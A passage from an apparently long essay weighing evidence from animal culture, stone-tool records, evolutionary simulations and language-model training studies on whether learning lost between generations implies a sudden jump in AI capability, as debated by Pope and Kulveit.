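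Some skills may not pass between individuals at all. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that none of four chimpanzees at one sanctuary learned to make and use sharp stone tools in any of six social learning conditions. Four animals are too few to establish what the species can do, but the result fits Pope's view of a narrow channel better than Kulveit's view.

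Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution*, also caution against inferring too much from a group that outperforms a lone learner. Being in a group may help individuals find a solution sooner, even when they could eventually have found it alone. Three months of failure therefore don't prove that no chimpanzee could invent the skill. This matters for claims about human uniqueness, but less for Pope's argument, because a chimpanzee that learns in a few hours what would otherwise take years has still received learning that would have died with its inventor.

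### Animal cultures that grow and then stop

Some animals build on what earlier generations learned. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep moved into areas where humans had wiped out the original herds. The new sheep did not migrate at first. Over decades and generations, their spring migrations grew longer, and individual sheep became better at reaching fresh grazing higher up. Bridges and colleagues recount an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found efficient routes sooner when researchers kept replacing one of the birds with a newcomer.

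These cases show accumulation, but the task limits how far it can go. Once a route is direct, it can't get any shorter, however much information the birds could pass on. The levelling-off therefore isn't evidence that transmission between the birds is saturated.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and other forms of non-genetic inheritance. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. According to them, human culture is distinctive because it never has to stop growing. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already argued that accumulation is not unique to humans, drawing on a growing number of observations of other species.

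ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of leafcutter ants. A young queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and queens have done this for so many millions of years that the fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. The example is weak evidence about lost learning because the changes are in the fungus and no ant had to learn them. Animal songs and tool use are closer to what Pope has in mind.

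Morgan and Feldman describe animal traditions that improve and then stall. This pattern looks like Pope's saturated channel, but their explanation is closer to Kulveit's. Morgan suggests that animals may have trouble imagining long sequences of actions, or goals within goals. To make his sons' breakfast, he has to fetch the equipment, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the result, and each stage has its own steps in a fixed order. An animal that can't think this way can't invent such a procedure and probably can't learn one from others either, so a limit on thought would also limit the channel.

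Experiments with people separate the two more cleanly, because every participant has a modern human brain. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which people take turns making paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, each learning from earlier participants. Improvement over these "generations" is more likely when people can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. The benefit of teaching and talking is good evidence for Pope, since better transmission lets more improvements accumulate without any change in the learners. The effect of group size fits Kulveit's idea of a search by many brains.

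Culture can also widen its own channel, as it did with writing and printing. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, note that open-ended culture lets societies keep increasing their capacity to store, transmit and process information. The earlier model can include this. Leave genes aside, and let the channel carry 300 units plus a share k of whatever the elders know. With 100 new discoveries per generation, knowledge then approaches a ceiling:

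ceiling = 400 ÷ (1 − k)

The ceiling is 400 units if k is zero, 800 if k is a half and 4,000 if k is nine-tenths. Once k reaches 1, there is no ceiling. A gradual rise in k, which is how far knowledge helps people pass on knowledge, could therefore have made little difference for a long time and then removed the limit. Kulveit thinks the evidence points to a threshold like this, which only humans have crossed so far. But in this model, the growth beyond the threshold still comes from discoveries that used to be lost when their discoverers died, so Pope could accept the threshold and keep his conclusion about AI.

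### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are the longest record of what human ancestors could make. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used them to estimate when people came to depend on knowledge from earlier generations. They counted the "procedural units" (roughly, the steps) in each toolmaking method. Their sample had 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

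They also estimated how complex a tool could become without cumulative culture, using the tools of living primates, the efforts of people with no experience of shaping stone, and experiments with random flaking. These usually took one to six steps. The table combines figures from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

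| Period | Steps per tool | Compared with the baseline of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Up to three times its maximum |

Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthal tools took nine to 13 steps to make, so the ability may have predated the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. The true date could be earlier. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have come first and left no trace.

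The result supports Pope's view that inherited knowledge mattered, but the timing doesn't look like the quick release of a huge stock. A span of 600,000 years is 30,000 generations of 20 years, and about 98% of it passed before farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. In the simple model, by contrast, an unlimited channel immediately multiplies each generation's gain by 101. Steps in toolmaking are an imperfect measure, since stone tools can only get so complex and people may have been accumulating other knowledge. Still, Pope probably has to assume that the channel widened in stages, as language, larger populations and writing each added to it. If those changes explain much of the gain, his account becomes hard to distinguish from Kulveit's.

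The record from before 600,000 years ago is harder to interpret. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the oldest well-defined tradition, the Oldowan, to about 2.9 million years ago. Its toolmakers struck sharp flakes from a stone core. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. If each generation learned the craft from the one before, a channel stayed open for over a million years while the tools' complexity barely rose, which would be a clear case of a raised level with almost no slope.

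But early toolmakers may not have needed to learn from each other. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil accidentally make sharp flakes like those of early toolmakers while cracking nuts. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* examines the dangers, time and materials involved, and finds only a weak case that toolmakers copied know-how. If they kept reinventing it, we can learn little from the unbroken record about what passed between generations.

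Some evidence supports Morgan's idea about goals within goals. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares how deeply actions are nested in chimpanzee tool use and human stone toolmaking. On a common scale, the estimates were −0.46 for chimpanzees, −0.04 for Oldowan toolmaking and 1.19 for the later Acheulean tradition, best known for its hand-axes. The ranges of uncertainty for chimpanzees and the Oldowan overlap, but the Acheulean is clearly higher. The Acheulean began more than a million years before Paige and Perreault's turning point, so toolmakers may have been able to handle nested procedures long before their knowledge began to accumulate quickly. If so, that ability was not enough by itself to cause the faster accumulation.

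A rising record of this kind can't show what drove it. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population with a trait that could range from 0 to 100 and started near 10. In one version, newcomers tended to copy whoever had the highest value. In another, they copied at random but tended to improve what they had copied. Either process alone raised the trait to the top of its range. Copying the best resembles Kulveit's search by a population, and improving what one inherits resembles Pope's account of individual learning that survives death. Both would produce much the same curve of tool complexity.

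### What each history implies for AI

If Pope's history is right, AI training has no comparable gain to release. But if culture was a new kind of search, AI systems might start one of their own by exchanging methods, keeping those that worked and building on them, even if training wastes little of what is learned. Kulveit thinks such a search would make sudden progress more likely, because human culture found several large sources of advantage in fairly quick succession. He also doubts that current training wastes as little as Pope believes, partly because a chatbot forgets in one conversation what it worked out in another.

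If a single discovery such as language caused the jump, AI systems already have it, because developers train them on human writing. A second jump would require another discovery of similar importance. Kulveit takes seriously a proposal by the technologist Eric Drexler that AI models could exchange knowledge much more efficiently in a form suited to them than in human language. Nobody knows how many discoveries of this size remain, and the number doesn't depend on how much learning gradient descent retains.

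Kulveit's main complaint is that nobody understands what happened in human history well enough to rule out the comparison with AI. He does not conclude that this history predicts a jump in AI, and he shares Pope's scepticism about other strong conclusions that people draw from human evolution. Doubt about Pope's account of the history changes the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. There, the human jump raised the chance of a general tendency towards sharp left turns only from 20% to 21%, because the jump was 95% likely even without that tendency. Suppose someone gives Pope's account an even chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the jump had a 10% chance without the tendency. The overall chance of a jump without the tendency is then 52.5%, and the 20% rises to 32%.

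## Simulations in which learners inherit what earlier learners knew

Stone tools and animal traditions can't show whether knowledge grew because a channel for passing it on opened or because someone had a new idea. A simulation can, because the researcher can keep the learners the same and change only whether their learning outlasts them. Such experiments date back to 1987 and have used evolving strings of bits, image classifiers and agents that explore small grids.

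### Learning that guides evolution and then disappears

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated animals that each have a small neural network with 20 possible connections. The network helps an animal breed only if all 20 are set correctly. Each connection is controlled by one gene, which can fix it correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave a switch for the animal to set by learning. On each learning trial, the animal sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it finds the right combination. Its offspring inherit its genes but none of its switch settings, so the generational loss is 100%.

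Without switches, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of genes. Only one is useful, and a nearly correct set is no fitter than any other wrong one. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem without switches.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) gives the settings for the version with switches. Each of 1,000 animals has 1,000 trials, and at the start half of the genes are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Only about three of the first 1,000 animals have no wrong gene. An animal with ten right genes and ten switches has a 62% chance of finding the one correct combination out of 1,024 in its 1,000 trials. These settings imply an average of about 0.6 successful animals in the first generation, compared with 0.001 if every gene were fixed at random.

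Once a few animals succeed, selection favours every extra right gene, because animals with fewer switches tend to succeed earlier and those that succeed earlier have more offspring. The wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, after only 20,000 animals have lived. Hinton and Nowlan compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

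The result slightly complicates Pope's accounting, in which a species without culture loses everything its brains learn. Animals don't inherit the switch settings. Even in the final population, about 45% of the genes are switches, so a typical animal has to set nine of them itself, with a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all right on each guess. But learning affects which animals breed, so a little information about what they learned reaches the genome. The share of learning that lasts is therefore slightly above zero, but too small to change Pope's overhang much.

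The speed of the change is a bigger problem for him. The population goes from almost no successes to mostly successes in 20 generations, even though no animal inherits anything another has learned. As with the magic spell in Kulveit's example, the rise comes once an animal finds the whole combination. So a sudden rise is not by itself a sign that lost learning has been released.

Houghton gets a similar rise without learning. He groups the animals in fours, and a group succeeds if, for every gene, at least one member has the right version. The average number of right genes climbs quickly from six to 16, where 97% of groups succeed. Pooling partial solutions has much the same effect as learning, which fits Kulveit's picture of many brains searching together.

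Both simulations use an extreme task, chosen because evolution alone can hardly solve it. Hinton and Nowlan say that their effect matters only for problems that evolution would struggle to solve without learning, and that nobody knows how common such problems are in nature.

### Passing on the learned solution

The obvious next experiment is to let offspring inherit what their parents learned, which is called Lamarckian inheritance after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. This would be very hard for real animals because, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, the body would have to work backwards from a learned skill to the genetic changes that would produce it. A simulation can avoid this difficulty by using one string of bits as both the genes and the learned solution. Gradient descent also avoids it by changing the weights directly.

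David Ackley and Michael Littman used this shortcut in 1994. Their simulated creatures worked on the "max-cut" problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each creature was a string of bits that assigned every point to a group, and during its life it made small changes to the string that raised its score. About a million creatures lived on a grid of 16,384 cells, bred within their own cell and occasionally moved to a nearby one. In one run the offspring received their parents' improved strings, and in the other they received the strings their parents were born with.

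In *Review of: "A Case for Lamarkian Evolution"*, Tzadik reports that with 320 points, the run with inheritance found the perfect answer after about 18,000 generations. The run without inheritance had not found it after 20,000, and was progressing so slowly that ten times as many generations would probably not have been enough. With 768 points, the experiment failed to converge.

The difference in scores was much less dramatic. According to Tzadik, the run without inheritance was only about 1.5% behind after 10,000 generations, but Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* describes the solutions found with inheritance as "almost twice as good". The two accounts may differ only in their baseline. The graph that Tzadik describes begins at 97,000, and his 1.5% implies scores of about 98,500 without inheritance and 100,000 with it. The score with inheritance would then be twice as far above the bottom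 of the graph.

On either reading, the gain is far below Pope's factor of 100,000. One likely reason is that each creature could learn most of a good solution in its own lifetime, so it lost little by not inheriting its parents' improvements. Nobody could rediscover metallurgy and calculus in one lifetime, so a simulation in which one lifetime is nearly enough will understate how much inheritance helped people. Ackley and Littman also compared two separate runs rather than switching inheritance on halfway through one, so their experiment shows how much inheritance helped but not how abruptly an existing population would have improved.

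### When inheritance makes things worse

Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, found cases in which inheriting what was learned leads to a worse answer. They analysed a problem with only 16 possible solutions, designed so that small improvements could lead away from the best one. Evolution without learning and evolution with inherited learning settled on the same local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists. When the creatures learned but did not pass on what they had learned, the population reached the best solution.

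Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, explain why this can happen, using a problem with a series of traps. A string of n bits is divided into blocks of length k, and the score rises whenever the next block from the left is all 1s. Until that block is complete, each 1 in it lowers the score, so a search that follows the score fills the block with 0s and gets stuck.

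Each kind of evolution escapes differently:

- Without learning, a mutation has to change all k zeros at once.
- With inherited learning, a mutation has to change k − 1 of them, and learning then supplies the last.
- With learning that is not inherited, the offspring's score is the score it reaches after learning. Many different strings lead to the same trap and so count as equally good, and the line of descent can drift among them, one mutation at a time, until it is within reach of a complete block.

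Benito and colleagues prove that, for a problem of n bits in blocks of k, the number of generations needed grows as n^(k+1) without learning, n^k with inherited learning, and n² with learning that is not inherited. For 100 bits in blocks of four, ignoring constant factors, that is ten billion, a hundred million and ten thousand generations.

These figures exclude the effort of learning. If one step of learning takes as much effort as testing n offspring, the two slower methods need about the same total effort. Non-inherited learning needs more than either when the blocks have two bits, about the same at three bits, and less beyond that. So whether inheritance is worth having depends on how deep the traps are.

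Benito and colleagues also ran a large practical test, with 540,000 runs on each of two problems. One was max-cut, and the other was to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. The table gives average scores for some of the networks, which the researchers generated by three standard methods (ER, BA and RB). Higher scores are better.

| Problem and network | No learning | Learning, not inherited | Learning, inherited |
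|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked points, small ER | 26.5 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| Unlinked points, large ER | 30.7 | 42.1 | 37.8 |
| Unlinked points, large RB | 31.2 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| Max-cut, large ER | 23,549 | 23,857 | 23,862 |
| Max-cut, large BA | 1,186 | 1,248 | 1,248 |

Learning helps everywhere, but inheriting its results makes little difference on max-cut and usually does harm on the unlinked-points problem. The comparison is unfair to the first column, because every method could test 40,000 offspring and learning steps did not count towards that limit. The "learning" in the unlinked-points problem is also very simple, since it only removes points that break the rule and never adds any. Neither weakness explains why inheritance fails to help.

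In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney warns against assuming that Lamarckian inheritance is the better method for most problems of this kind, or even the better model of culture. The second warning is sensible, because children do not inherit their parents' knowledge. They have to learn it again, and can depart from it as they do. Gradient descent builds directly on its own earlier steps, so it is closer to the Lamarckian simulations and might share their tendency to get stuck.

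### A machine-learning method with two loops

Few AI developers evolve strings of bits, but some have built systems in which one learning process shapes another. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the best-known example, a method called MAML for training a network that can learn a new task from a few examples. Pope cites it as evidence that the benefits of a large inner process don't outweigh its drawbacks.

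MAML's inner loop adjusts a copy of the network's starting weights with a few steps of gradient descent on one task. The outer loop measures how well the adjusted copy does on further examples of that task, changes the starting weights so that future copies will adapt better, and discards the copy. The starting weights resemble a genome and each copy resembles a short life, but the outer loop calculates how each change to the starting weights would have affected the copy after its learning, whereas natural selection depends only on which animals bred.

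Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, asked how much the copies learn. In their main test, a network sorts images into five categories after seeing one or five labelled examples of each, so random guessing would score 20%. They removed the inner loop piece by piece. In the third row below, the network does not adapt to a new task at all and only compares each new image with the labelled ones.

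| Use of the inner loop | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, in training and testing | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only, in training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Last layer only in training, none in testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| None in training or testing | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| None, with an untrained network | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Almost all of the inner loop was unnecessary. The starting weights already contained general ways of describing images, and the copies mostly reused them. Cutting the loop down to the last layer also made training 1.7 times faster.

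Pope adds that the researchers could even remove the inner loop entirely, but this is true only of testing. When they removed it from training as well, accuracy fell by about 10 points with one example and 19 with five. With five examples, the trained network did no better than an untrained one. So the small inner loop was essential for shaping what the outer loop kept, even though the method always throws away the inner loop's results.

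The experiment supports Pope on the narrower point that developers gain little by giving the inner process most of the computing. It is weaker evidence about how large an overhang could be, because each copy took only five learning steps in training and had little to lose. The finding also may not extend beyond familiar kinds of images. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a later variant of MAML that outperformed it when the test images came from a different dataset, and concludes that reusing old features may not be the best strategy there.

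Later language models showed the opposite trend. Their inner loop, in-context learning, became more useful with scale.

### A chain of generations against one long life

The simulations of evolution compare inheriting earlier learning with losing it. Pope's claim about AI raises a harder comparison, between a chain of learners that each die and a single learner that never does. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* using reinforcement-learning agents, programs that act in a simulated world.

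Each new agent starts from scratch, in a world where it can see an agent from the previous generation at work. It receives no copy of the older agent's weights and no reward for imitation. It can follow the older agent when that helps and otherwise explore on its own. The chance of seeing the older agent falls steadily to zero over the new agent's life, so by the end the new agent has to manage alone and can serve as an example to the next generation.

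The researchers built two versions. For accumulation in weights, a lifetime is a whole training run, and every generation begins with new random weights. For accumulation in context, the weights stay fixed after an initial period of training, and a lifetime is a short series of attempts at one task. The agent keeps what it finds out in a temporary memory, somewhat like a language model's context window, and the next generation starts with that memory empty.

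The simulations used three tasks. In the first, agents have to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In the second, they have to visit three types of goal in an unknown order on a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, a version of the travelling salesperson problem, they look for a short route through a set of cities without being told where all of them are.

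With accumulation in weights, the second generation on the digit task outperformed a single agent trained for as long as five generations combined. On the grid, the chain beat an agent trained for as long as four generations. On the route task, the chain took two generations to overtake an agent with five generations' worth of training, but later generations added little. Accumulation in context also beat single lifetimes on all three tasks. On the route task, however, the agent meant to learn over one long life made no real progress in training, so the researchers could compare the chain only with an agent trained on shorter lives.

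A chain that deletes its weights at every generation can therefore beat a learner that never starts again. Cook and colleagues attribute this to "primacy bias", the tendency of a network to get stuck on what it learns early and stop improving. A fresh network doesn't yet have this problem. But every generation started fresh, and the later ones still did better than the first, so they must also have learned from their predecessors.

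In the earlier formula, learners acquire an amount L and a share f of it lasts. The single agent has a high f but its L shrinks as it ages, while the chain has a lower f but its L is restored at every generation. Suppose a new learner acquires 100 units of knowledge in its first period, 50 in its second, 25 in its third and so on, and forgets nothing. Suppose also that each generation of a chain lives for one period, learns 100 units and passes on 60% of all it knows.

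| Period | One continuous learner | Chain that loses 40% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 160 |
| 3 | 175 | 196 |
| 4 | 188 | 218 |
| 5 | 194 | 231 |

The continuous learner can never exceed 200 units, while the chain approaches 250. With these numbers, the chain has the higher limit as long as each learner passes on more than half of what it knows. If the continuous learner did not slow down, it would reach 500 units by the fifth period, twice the chain's limit.

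Cook and colleagues reset the last two layers of a single agent's policy network (the part that chooses its actions), and this reduced the agent's premature commitment. A remedy for the slowing can therefore provide some of the benefit of a new generation, but combining resets with generations worked better than either alone.

The comparison may make the chain look better than it is. To match experience, the researchers multiplied the length of a lifetime by the number of generations, but each generation contained between three and eight agents. In some tasks, only the best agent in a generation became the example for the next, a form of selection that a single learner can't benefit from. The tasks were also tiny, and most experiments took less than 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

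Accumulation also depended on how accurate the teacher was. To prepare agents for accumulation in context, the researchers first trained them beside an artificial expert whose accuracy they could adjust. On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate expert later accumulated less, apparently because they had come to rely on copying and explored too little. If the expert was too erratic, agents never learned to use an example at all. Pope's formula leaves out the possibility that a channel can carry a great deal and still hold back accumulation.

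Agents built on language models could form a similar chain by leaving text for their successors. Cook and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues' *Cultural evolution in populations of large language models* (2024) as an early step in this direction. Text can record reasons and failed attempts as well as successful actions, so it could convey more than a demonstration does. A fair test would compare the chain with a single agent that has the same total computing budget and can periodically clear its context window and restart from its own notes. If that agent did as well as the chain, the benefit would come from the fresh starts and the written record, and would not require separate generations.

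Pope's argument must account for these results, because Cook and colleagues found a gain over a learner that had discarded very little. The 1/f limit does not apply to this gain, which comes from learning that the single agent never did. On these small tasks, however, most of the gain came within a generation or two, and on the route task it soon levelled off. AI developers also already combine fresh weights with distillation from older models, so if premature commitment is a serious problem for large language models, they are already using part of the remedy.

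## How much of what training shows a model stays in its weights

Pope's argument holds only if f, the share of learning that lasts, is close to one for gradient descent. Every training step changes the weights, but later steps can undo the change, and a model may keep a fact in a form it can hardly use. Researchers have measured both kinds of loss by teaching language models things that nobody had written about before.

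### The fortieth government of Mars

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used OLMo, a language model whose makers publish its training data and versions saved during training. They resumed pre-training from versions that had been trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They added 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the usual training text.

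The researchers showed the model 40 of the passages ten times each in identical words, at intervals of 100 steps. They showed it another 40 passages ten times each in different paraphrases, and the last 40 only once. After each step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of each test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some could be completed only by combining facts from different parts of the passage.

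The right endings became more probable soon after each exposure, then less probable until the next one. The gain was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined facts. The gains added up over ten exposures because the model kept at least some of each gain until the next exposure.

After the last exposure, forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Each tenfold increase in the amount of further training removed about the same number of percentage points from the gain, which the researchers measured in the logarithm of the probability. Their fitted lines amount to this rule:

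share of the gain left = a × log₁₀(T ÷ t)

Here t is the number of steps since the last exposure, T is the number of steps after which nothing would be left, and a is the rate of forgetting. The table applies the rule to the model with seven billion weights, starting from 500 billion tokens. For copied sentences after ten identical passages, a is 0.25 and T is about 25,000. For combined facts after ten paraphrases, a is 0.15 and T is about 181,000.

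| Steps since the last exposure | Other text read since then | Gain left, copied sentences | Gain left, combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million tokens | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% | 19% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% | 13% |

The experiment ended about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so the bottom two rows are extrapolations. Each percentage is relative to that column's own gain, which was smaller to begin with for combined facts. Identical passages gave larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end the remaining gains were about the same.

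### How often a fact has to appear

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate a fact. If the fact turns up less often, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, however long training lasts. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 15 times, evenly spaced, in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens. This is a rough guide at best, because the estimate comes from passages that the model had seen ten times in quick succession, and because a real fact gets support from related facts elsewhere in the data.

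The threshold also depends on the size of the model and the size of the batch, which is the amount of text used for each training step. For copied sentences, the threshold was about 40 billion tokens in a model with one billion weights and 105 billion tokens in the larger model. When the researchers cut the batch to a sixteenth of its usual size, the larger model's threshold fell to about 2.8 billion tokens. Most of that 37-fold drop occurs because smaller batches mean more steps for the same amount of text. Measured in steps, the threshold fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000.

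The model gained about as much from each exposure to a new fact after training on 1.5 trillion tokens as it did after 170 billion, while a larger model gained more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues suggest that models improve with more data because more facts appear often enough to be retained, rather than because the ability to learn facts suddenly emerges. That fits Pope's expectation of smooth progress. However, the study measured probabilities rather than written answers, and a steady rise in probability could still look sudden to a user once the right answer becomes the most likely one.

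These results mean that no single value of f describes gradient descent. The rules of grammar recur in almost every batch, so training reinforces them before they fade, and f is close to one. For a fact that appears once in a trillion tokens, f is close to zero. By the 1/f formula, a channel that preserved such facts could increase the number that last by a very large factor.

This loss is less serious than the loss at death, though, because the training text survives. When a person dies, whatever they told nobody is gone. A document that a model has forgotten is still on a disk, and software can search for it and put it in the context window. Developers can already get much of the benefit of a model that never forgets a rare fact this way. Search helps less when nobody knows what to look for, as when two obscure results would together solve a problem but no one has connected them. To connect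 them, a model has to hold both results in a form it can use unprompted.

### Knowing the steps but not the theorem

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in the discussion of Pope's essay that training fails at this. He thinks current models do not have their own equivalent of cultural accumulation, and that Pope's premise is therefore false.

Ruthenis asks readers to imagine a mathematician who proves a theorem and shows it to a colleague. The colleague can then use the theorem without working through the proof again. After a thousand such exchanges, one person can easily draw on a thousand pieces of other people's thinking. A language model that proves a theorem soon runs out of context space, and training then adjusts its weights to make the successful steps more likely. This makes it better at proving similar things, but Ruthenis argues that it needs many more training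 examples of the theorem being applied correctly before it can apply the theorem to a new problem. He compares this to professors who lead students through exercises and then wipe the students' memory of the facts, leaving only the practised skill.

Ruthenis's evidence is the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". For example, a model may answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, yet fail to answer when asked who Pfeiffer's son is. Ruthenis thinks a person who heard the first fact would immediately grasp the second.

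Other commenters doubted that people are so different from models. One said they had to practise flash cards in both directions, and guessed that only about 20% of what they learned of the Greek alphabet in one direction carried over to the other. Another had just learned the name of Cruise's mother from the discussion, but expected not to remember who "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" was a month later. People can easily reverse a sentence they still have in mind, as models can with a sentence in the context window. If these commenters are right, Ruthenis was comparing a person's short-term memory with a model's long-term memory.

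Ruthenis replied that people get more from a new idea than the ability to recall it. Even without practice, they have some sense of where it might be useful, and he considers these small contributions crucial. This claim is more interesting than the original, but the reversal curse is poor evidence for it, since someone who fails to recall a name may still see the uses of an idea.

A third commenter pointed out that a model can often get around the problem in two steps. It recalls who Cruise's mother is and writes the name down, then reads the relation backwards. This works if the question gives the model a reason to think of Cruise. A question that mentions only Pfeiffer gives no such reason, so a model with plenty of time to reason may still not find the fact.

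### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information. In one condition, they put the training documents into the model's context window. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same documents. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of data.

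One test used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film that doesn't exist. For some of them, the training documents always gave the name before the description, and the model then had to pick the right name from four when given the description. It was almost always right when it had the documents in context but almost never right after fine-tuning, although guessing would have given 25%.

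Forgetting alone can't explain a score below chance. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always favored those names, whatever the question. It had learned a tendency to end sentences with them, which overrode anything it might have learned about the right answer. The near-zero score therefore understates how much the model learned.

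A richer test gave a less extreme result. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with invented ones, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. After fine-tuning alone, the model did better than chance at reversing these facts, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. It still did worse than it did with the articles in context, even though the context held only about an eighth of them. The researchers limited the context because longer ones had confused the model.

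Both methods did poorly when the articles stated only which larger category a category belonged to and the model had to infer the rest. Using the context window gave little advantage in these cases.

Lampinen and colleagues then narrowed the gap by using a model to expand the training data. The model generated rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. For each document, it also used the whole collection as context to generate inferences that combined that document with the others. When the researchers fine-tuned again with this text added, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the invented celebrities as the model with everything in context, and it did better on several of the other tests.

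Everything in the added text was already stated or implied in the collection, but plain fine-tuning had not taught the model the implied conclusions. This supports Ruthenis's complaint that reading a statement doesn't teach a model its consequences, but it also shows that developers can use extra computing to teach the model many of them.

These results may not generalise far. The study covered one model, which is now old, and mostly used nonsense words. It scored the model on the probability it gave to each possible answer, so the model could not first recall a fact in its original direction and then reason from it. The fine-tuning also needed precautions, such as including ordinary questions and answers in the hierarchy articles to keep the new material from damaging the model's ability to answer questions at all.

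### Learning a procedure by being told

Ruthenis's theorem is closer to a procedure than to a fact about a celebrity, because someone who understands it can apply it to new cases. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a procedure from a description alone. They generated short programs that do arithmetic on whole numbers and gave each a made-up name. They then checked whether a model that had read a program during training could work out the program's output for a new input when the prompt gave only its name.

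Models that trained only on the text of the test programs scored very low, in some cases close to zero. Splitting training into two stages worked better. The model first trained on 100 other programs, each with 30 worked examples of what it does, and then on the text of the test programs without any examples. After both stages, a model with 14 billion weights gave the right output for the test programs 37% of the time.

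For a model prepared in this way, reading one program worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of it. That contradicts the strong form of Ruthenis's claim, that a model always needs many demonstrations. But the preparation itself consisted of many demonstrations, and the model still did worse than when the program was in its prompt. The method also worked poorly unless the researchers varied the wording around each program.

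After learning two programs separately, models could sometimes run one on the output of the other, though the smaller models could do this only when they wrote out their reasoning. Models learned programs more easily in code than in English, and this difference was larger for smaller models. In a test with ciphers, a model trained on the rule did better on unusual settings than one trained on examples that mostly used common settings. Training on both the rule and examples gave the best results.

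The most important result for Pope comes from reversing the order of the stages. The model first read all the programs, including the test programs, and could not run them. After it practised on some of them, it also got better at running the others. Its weights had held knowledge it could not use, and practice on other programs made some of that knowledge usable. This is a small overhang in the strict sense, since one change released a stock of learning that was already there.

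Large models may not contain much of this unusable knowledge for the right kind of practice to release all at once. When Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment with real programming problems, of a kind that probably appeared often in the model's pre-training data, reading the test programs first gave no clear advantage over practice alone. Ordinary training may already have made most of the knowledge about familiar material usable. Any large stock of unusable knowledge is more likely to lie in subjects where the training data contains many descriptions but little practice.

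### One bit for ten thousand tokens

Reinforcement learning supplies the practice, but it brings in very little information from outside. In pre-training, every word of a human text can correct the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and often learns only whether the final answer passed or failed. If it passes with probability p, the average information in that verdict is:

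H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

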